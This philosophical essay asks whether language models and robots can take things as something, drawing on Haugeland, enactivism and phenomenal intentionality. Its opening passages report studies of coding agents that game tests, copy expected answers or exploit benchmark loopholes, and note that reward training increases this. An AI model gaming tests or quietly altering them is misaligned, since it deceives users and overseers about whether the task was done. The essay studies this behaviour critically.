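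The agent may still be able to distinguish solving the problem from passing the tests. To store the expected answers, it may well have had to represent the two as different and then settle for passing the tests. Unlike Smith's computer, which doesn't know about the swap, this agent may know the difference and act as if it were unimportant. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that leading models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of deriving them, and that some exploit such shortcuts even when they can recognise that they are in a benchmark. This is good evidence of cheating, but weaker evidence that the models confuse a working program with a description of one, because a copied answer can still repair the program.

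Failures in larger software projects are a closer parallel to the USB stick. *SpecBench* (2026) studied software of 1,500 to 110,000 lines and traced the failures to agents building features in isolation, not to tampering with tests. Each feature could fit its own description even though the whole program didn't work, and an agent that checked only the features would see no sign of the problem.

Training probably encourages agents to settle for passing the tests. If passing earns the reward, training can favour whatever passes, just as it favoured the wolf classifier's response to snow. *SpecBench* cites a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised the rate at which models exploited loopholes from 0.6% to 13.9%. If training is the main reason agents settle for the tests, the fault is in what people reward, and the agents' behaviour gives us little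 reason to think that no computer could answer to the task itself.

A more direct experiment would give an agent a correct program and a faulty test. The agent could break the program to satisfy the test, quietly change the test, or keep the program and report that the test is wrong. Only an agent that reported the fault would be doing what Haugeland's player does. The report would be stronger evidence if nobody had asked for it and a false claim of success would have earned a higher score.

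### People, animals and the trouble with commitment

People often fail this demand too. A student who memorises the answers to old exam papers satisfies the examiner without learning the subject. Smith could accept this, since he called judgement the standard to which human thinking "should aspire", and someone who falls short of a standard may still be subject to it. Haugeland claimed only that the deeper responsibility exists "at least sometimes and in some people". But if only some people need to check, the student can rely on them, and a language model can rely on what they wrote. Haugeland would need to explain why their care extends to the careless student and not to the model. He could say that the student *could* take responsibility, but that reply depends on his claim that no computer could.

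Animals raise a different difficulty. A dog that digs for a bone and doesn't find it will dig somewhere else, but it can hardly insist that bones don't vanish. Haugeland presented his account as one of the original intentionality that, as far as we know, only people have. Even if he is right, a dog or a robot that doesn't meet his demand might still take things as something in a less demanding way. MacIntyre's young cat corrected its mistake about the shrew, apparently without any view about what is possible for shrews. So the demand is much more plausible as a condition on judging that a chair will serve as a step than as a condition on treating it as one.

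It is also unclear how anyone could measure commitment. Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, draws on Sellars and Haugeland to argue that genuine rule-following "cannot be established from a third person point of view", and that we have to take up the perspective of people who share the rules and keep adjusting their behaviour to one another. If so, no record of behaviour could prove that an artificial agent, or a person, is committed to anything, and we would have to decide whether the agent belongs among those who share the practice.

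The alternative is to define commitment by what it leads a taker to do. A committed agent would check its work without prompting, admit failure even when concealing it would benefit the agent, and investigate a conflict until it found the cause. Experiments could then provide evidence about whether an agent is committed, and some agents might turn out to be. Anyone who still denies that those agents care has to explain what caring would add to this behavior.

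### Whether caring changes everything else

Lemelin grants that language models can now do most of what Haugeland thought was hard for programs. ChatGPT, for example, correctly explained why the raincoat and not the bathtub was wet. Lemelin uses the term "additive" for views such as the one that models have most of what understanding requires and lack only care. These views treat understanding as something a system could reach by adding parts, such as more data or a sense of self.

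Lemelin instead defends a "transformative" account, adapted from Matthew Boyle's distinction about human and animal minds. According to Boyle, having reason changes what perceiving is, so reason is not a layer on top of a kind of perception that we share with animals. Lemelin thinks that care changes our other abilities in a similar way. A person's reading and a model's processing of the same text are then different abilities, even if they lead to the same words. Defenders of machine understanding often point out that birds and aeroplanes both fly, though they do it differently. Lemelin replies that the comparison doesn't carry over to understanding, because the person and the model are not doing the same thing.

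This explains why better performance doesn't change his mind, but it is hard to see what would. He says that models don't understand because things "are not available for them in the first place". Yet an agent that kept looking for the owner's stick after a swap, or defended a correct program against a faulty test, would be responding to a thing and not only to a description of it. If care transforms abilities, it should make some difference to how they work, perhaps in how far an agent will go to settle a conflict that nobody else has noticed, because otherwise it would explain nothing about what people or machines do.

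Haugeland admired science because it "sticks its neck out" by making claims that results could overturn, and he criticised astrology for not doing so. His remark about computers meets this standard if it implies, for instance, that agents will keep settling for passing the tests even when that doesn't accomplish the task, but not if its defenders would repeat it whatever the agents did.

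## Whether the taker must be alive or conscious

Haugeland required that things matter to a taker, but not that the taker have a living body. Other philosophers think that nothing can matter to a system unless it is alive, or unless it is conscious. Lerchner required his mapmaker to be both, but a system can meet one condition without the other. A bacterium is alive but probably not conscious, and a computer, if it could be conscious, would be so without being alive.

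### Why sugar is food for a bacterium

Enactivists in cognitive science hold that living things give their surroundings meaning by what they do to stay alive. Francisco Varela called this activity "sense-making". His collaborator Thompson (2004) illustrates it in *Life and mind* with bacteria that swim towards sugar. They tumble until they happen to face a direction in which the concentration rises, then swim forward. A chemist can describe the sucrose molecule completely without mentioning food. Sucrose is food only in relation to the metabolism that a bacterium has to keep running.

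The account relies on three technical terms. A system has *autopoiesis*, or self-production, if it has a boundary containing a network of chemical reactions that keep rebuilding both themselves and the boundary. Thompson holds that any such system has the organisation of minimal life. But autopoiesis alone only distinguishes a cell that continues from one that falls apart, and leaves nothing better or worse for the cell in the meantime. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's capacity to register that its state is approaching the limit of what it can survive, and to act to move away from that limit. A system is *precarious* if its parts would decay or stop working without the rest of the system to sustain them. Froese (2017), in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, argues that life matters to an individual because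 it must constantly create the conditions of its own existence.

We can set out the argument for making life a condition as follows:

1. A thing has an aspect *for* a taker only if something can go well or badly for that taker.
2. Things can go well or badly only for a system that has to keep itself going in precarious conditions.
3. Only living things, or machines organised like them, have to do this.

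The second premise is the weakest, because training or selection might also give a system standards. The third depends on what counts as being organised like a living thing.

Even if life is necessary for taking-as, it may not be enough. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* bacteria swim towards some chemicals they can't use, such as D-fucose, which resembles the sugar galactose. On the enactive view, a bacterium that does this has made a mistake by its own standard, which it has because it is alive. But its receptors respond to the molecule's structure, not to whether it is nourishing. As with the frog and the pellet, nothing the bacterium does shows that it takes D-fucose as food.

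Margaret Boden objects that a bacterium's swimming towards sugar is adaptation and shouldn't be called "cognition". Thompson answers that sense-making is what keeps an organism adapted. He doesn't claim that sense-making is conscious, because he thinks subjective experience probably requires a nervous system. If he is right about sense-making, a bacterium can treat sugar as food without consciously experiencing it that way.

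### Machines with needs of their own

Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, doubt that neural networks or robots have solved what they call the problem of meaning. They agree with enactivists that things are meaningful for living beings because those beings' existence is precarious. On this view, a household robot may handle a chair well, but the chair is good or bad only for the people who use it.

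Researchers have tried to give machines needs in several ways. Di Paolo simulated a robot that steered towards a light using a neural network whose connections changed whenever a neuron's activity left a certain range. When he swapped the robot's left and right sensors, it turned away from the light. In time it learned to approach the light again, although nothing had prepared it for the swap. The changes that restored the network's stability had also restored the behaviour. But artificial evolution had linked stability to approaching the light in this robot, and another network might be just as stable while ignoring the light.

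EcoBot-III, a robot from 2010, carries microbes that digest organic waste and generate its electricity. It has to feed to keep moving, but it doesn't build or repair its body from what it eats, and if it runs out of food, someone can refill it a month later. Kevin Warwick and colleagues connected a wheeled robot to a culture of rat neurons. Those cells have needs, but laboratory staff look after them wherever the robot drives, so nothing the robot encounters is good or bad for them. A living part is therefore not enough, because what the system does must also affect whether its needs are met.

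*The Problem of Meaning* considers a less demanding condition, sensorimotor autonomy, in which stable patterns of sensing and moving keep themselves going, somewhat as habits do. Such patterns could give an agent norms, since some events would support them and others would disrupt them. A machine could then have norms without a metabolism. But a robot stuck in a corner, turning from one wall to the other, also repeats a self-sustaining pattern, and we wouldn't say it was doing well. Defenders need to say which patterns give rise to norms.

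It is hard to know how much of an organism a robot must copy. *Robotics, biological grounding and the Fregean tradition* calls this the "biological grounding problem" and remarks that once we ask what a robot must replicate, a full replication of biological features seems necessary. Müller (2013), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, thinks the only sensible problem is how to explain and reproduce the behavioural ability and function of meaning in machines. Engineers can test for these, but an enactivist will say that they leave out whether anything matters to the machine.

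Thompson mentions a more radical obstacle, raised by the biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen argued that an organism produces all its own efficient causes, and that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate this kind of organisation. If he was right, no program could be alive just by running. But others dispute his conclusion, and it wouldn't rule out an artificial chemical system that rebuilt itself as a cell does.

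### Standards without metabolism

Teleosemantic theories, which trace standards to selection or training, account well for standards that have little to do with staying alive. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, yet its sting has worked as it should. Someone who reads a badly written *a* as an *o* has made a mistake even if the mistake does her no harm.

Enactivists can reply that the bee belongs to a colony that sustains itself, and that human standards grew out of the needs of living bodies through habits and shared practices. They can add that a trained classifier has nothing to gain from a correct answer. They also have a better answer to the case of Swampman, who has no history but has a metabolism, so food is good for him from the start.

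However, the reply about reading weakens the case that the taker must be alive. If the difference between *a* and *o* doesn't have to serve the reader's metabolism, we need a reason why anything that observes this difference must have a metabolism. Human standards began with living bodies, but other systems might acquire similar standards in another way.

The appeal to precariousness also needs care. A robot can sit switched off for a year and stay intact, which most animals could not survive, but bacterial spores can lie dormant for years with hardly any metabolism and then revive. An enactivist could say that sugar matters to a bacterium only while the bacterium is active. In that case, a low battery might matter to a robot while it is running, unless there is a further reason to require that the robot rebuild its own parts.

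In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi raise a problem for enactivism. If physical laws determine what a bacterium does, its receptors and flagella fully explain why it swims towards sugar, and sugar's meaning to it seems to make no difference. They propose that nature is not fully deterministic at the scale of living things. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer accepts this step as necessary but considers it insufficient. It is hard to see why it is necessary, since chance would not make sugar's meaning affect what the bacterium does. A better answer is that bacteria have this mechanism through selection, because sugar fed their ancestors. But training can explain a network's mechanisms in a similar way.

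### Experience as the source of content

According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, intentionality comes from phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions. The strong version, which Angela Mendelovici defends, is that experience constitutes all intentional states. The moderate version, which most defenders hold, also allows for states that derive their intentionality at least partly from experience. The weak version is only that experience constitutes some intentional states, so it sets no condition for the rest.

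Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that experience is inherently about things. Someone who sees a red pen on a table sees the red as the colour of the pen, and sees the pen in a particular place in a room. Horgan and Tienson think there is also something it is like to have a thought, such as wondering whether to cook meatloaf. They argue that two creatures with exactly the same experiences throughout their lives would share many perceptual contents, and therefore many beliefs.

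Suppose a computer gives a brain in a vat the same stimulation that a woman's brain receives while she lies on a beach. The brain in the vat would seem to have the same experiences and to take itself to be on a beach, although it isn't. If so, experience is enough to supply the aspect under which something is taken, and the world determines whether that thing is taken correctly.

Uriah Kriegel argues that we can think about Bigfoot even if no such creature exists, but we can't stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist. He concludes that thinking about something is not a relation, and that it is best explained as a way of experiencing. Brentano's suggestion that thinking is only "quasi-relational" was a step in this direction.

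Defenders of the phenomenal view also argue that only conscious experience makes content definite enough. Whenever a rabbit causes a thought, so do its attached parts, yet we can think of one without the other. Defenders say that thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of attached rabbit parts, and that this difference fixes the content. Woodward goes further and argues that causal relations alone can't give anything intentionality.

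This is the weakest premise of the argument, because many people find no such difference when they reflect, or notice only different words and images. A feeling also seems unable to settle Kripke's question about addition, since the feeling of meaning "plus" would have to determine the right answer to sums the person has never considered. The encyclopedia adds that if experience determines content and physical facts don't, then experience must be something beyond the physical facts, which many philosophers won't accept.

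Some philosophers deny that experience is enough for perceptual content. *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (Mendelovici 2023) discusses David Papineau's view that sensory experiences merely happen to correlate with things in the world, and that how they feel doesn't by itself give them truth conditions. Charles Siewert had argued that if it looks to someone as if there is an X-shaped thing in front of her, she is right or wrong depending on what is there, and no one has to interpret her experience first. This fits ordinary seeing well, but Papineau can answer that "it looks as if" already describes the experience by what usually causes it.

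### Seeing and thinking without consciousness

Searle denied that either behaviour or unconscious brain activity could determine which aspect a mental state has. He concluded that an unconscious state has an aspect only if it is disposed to produce a conscious state, and he called this the connection principle. For example, a sleeping woman's belief that a chair is sturdy is a readiness to think so when she is awake.

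Experiments on unconscious perception challenge the claim that only consciousness can determine an aspect. In a 1980 study by Anthony Marcel, people saw sequences such as "tree", "palm", "wrist" and had to decide quickly whether the last item was a word. When they could see "palm" clearly, it helped them recognise "wrist" if the first word was "hand", but not if it was "tree". When a pattern followed "palm" so quickly that they weren't aware of the word, "palm" helped in both cases.

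If the result holds, a word can activate its meanings even when the person shown it doesn't consciously see it. The result also suggests that consciousness plays some part in settling on one meaning. Critics doubted whether people in such early experiments were unaware of the words, so the evidence is not decisive. In any case, language models use context to settle on a sense of "bank", so unless they are conscious, selecting a meaning doesn't require consciousness.

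Searle could say that the activity caused by the unseen word has no content of its own and that psychologists merely describe it as if it did. Other defenders of phenomenal intentionality reply differently. Horgan and Tienson allow unconscious states to have content because of their functional relations to conscious ones. Kriegel appeals to the conscious states of a possible ideal interpreter. Mendelovici denies that unconscious states have content, but allows that some processes we consider unconscious may involve experiences we are unaware of.

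Each reply has a drawback. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that Searle has no plausible definition of "potentially conscious" that still rules out the unconscious states cognitive science relies on. Horgan and Tienson have to explain why functional relations can pass content on but never produce it. Kriegel's account again relies on an interpreter, though only a possible one. Mendelovici's suggestion protects the theory from counterexamples but makes it hard to test, since any apparently unconscious perception might involve an experience that nobody can report.

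Robert Van Gulick thinks the problem is the notion of aspectual shape. If "aspect" means how things seem to a conscious subject, the connection principle follows almost by definition. If it means only that a system represents a thing in one way rather than another, we need a further argument that unconscious systems can't do this.

### Hieroglyphs, feelings and mathematical groups

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that even a conscious language model might not mean anything by its words. He imagines a person copying Egyptian hieroglyphs that she can't read. She is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they have meaning only for people who know the script. Krzanowski calls this goal-directedness "procedural intentionality" and contrasts it with "semantic intentionality", which requires states that can be right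 or wrong for the system itself.

The case shows that a conscious person can write signs without understanding them, but not that she could be conscious without taking anything as anything. She sees the signs as shapes to copy, and perhaps sees one of them as an owl. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, *her experiences* have content, but not everything she writes has to mean something to her. To refute the theory, Krzanowski would need an example of a conscious being whose experiences were about nothing.

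His example is more convincing if we ask what judging requires. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, similarly separates basic awareness from a standpoint from which a subject can judge how things are and revise its judgements in light of reasons. A creature could see a chair as firm without being able to defend the claim that it is firm.

Krzanowski denies that current language models are committed to the truth of what they write, because training optimises probabilities. He adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would also write fluently. This shows only that a model can be fluent without representing anything, as Grindrod's example of an invented language also shows. Krzanowski grants that a model may have representational structure and that commitment could in principle emerge from a complex organisation. His weakest premise is therefore that present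 models contain no mechanism for commitment, since a description of their training can't establish that.

Masi (2024), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, argues that for symbols to mean something to a subject, the subject probably has to be conscious. He claims that symbols and patterns mean nothing in themselves. Rubin's figure, for example, can look like a vase or two faces, and nothing in the ink determines which. He then argues that human feedback, images and a robot body may help a system use symbols correctly, but don't explain why the symbols should mean anything to it. He therefore distinguishes a "functional" general intelligence, which would perform like a person, from a "phenomenal" one, which would also understand.

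The figure supports Masi's first step, but it shows only that something has to select a reading, not whether that thing has to be conscious. His last step is weaker still. If "meaning to a subject" includes how things feel, he has assumed from the start that such meaning requires consciousness. Otherwise, he has to explain how feeling provides meaning. The redness of blood may help someone understand "red", but it is much less clear which feeling would make "justice" mean justice.

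Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, argue that understanding does not require consciousness. They distinguish the structure of meaning from a conscious being's access to it. For example, once mathematicians had defined the concept of a group, it had consequences that nobody had yet thought of. In their view, language models are sensitive to this kind of structure, and so understand language without experiencing its meaning.

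The argument needs to show that something can grasp facts about groups without consciousness, but the example shows only that those facts can hold when no one is conscious of them. They also held before there were computers, and nothing understood them then. The claim about sensitivity is the stronger part of the case, and experiments such as exchanging "spider" for "ant" can support it. The paper also argues that quantum mathematics describes the structure of meaning in both human and machine language. But models learn from human text, so they could reproduce its statistical structure without understanding it.

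The paper accepts that Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, because its rulebook is too primitive to model the meanings of the language. But Searle stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. If such answers require a model of meaning, the rulebook must contain one, and the paper should conclude that the room understands Chinese.

### A language model and a robot that must feed itself

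The disagreements are easier to compare if we imagine a robot that must gather its own fuel and repair its own parts to avoid breaking down permanently. It tests a chair before climbing on it because a fall could destroy the robot. Current language models have no comparable need, since their stored parameters remain intact whether they answer well, badly or not at all.

| View | Present-day language model | Robot that must maintain itself |
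|---|---|---|
| Taking-as requires life | Takes nothing as anything, because it doesn't maintain itself | Could take the chair as safe or dangerous, if its organisation is enough like an organism's |
| Function or training is enough | Can represent aspects that training told apart | Can do so too, and can learn from the chair itself |
| All content comes from experience | Has no content of its own unless it is conscious | The same, however urgent its needs |
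| Krzanowski's view | Would lack meaning even if conscious, without commitment to truth | Needs would give it goals, but not yet beliefs |
| Masi's view | Uses words competently without intrinsic understanding | A body and needs don't help unless it also has experience |
| Understanding without consciousness | Understands language | Needs nothing further from its body to understand language |

The entries for experience apply to the strong version of the phenomenal theory. On Kriegel's version, an ideal interpreter might correctly credit an unconscious robot with taking the chair as a step, though the robot's intentionality would derive from the interpreter's. The theory also allows for conscious machines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, consciousness might consist in functional roles or in tracking things in the world, and an engineer could build either into a machine.
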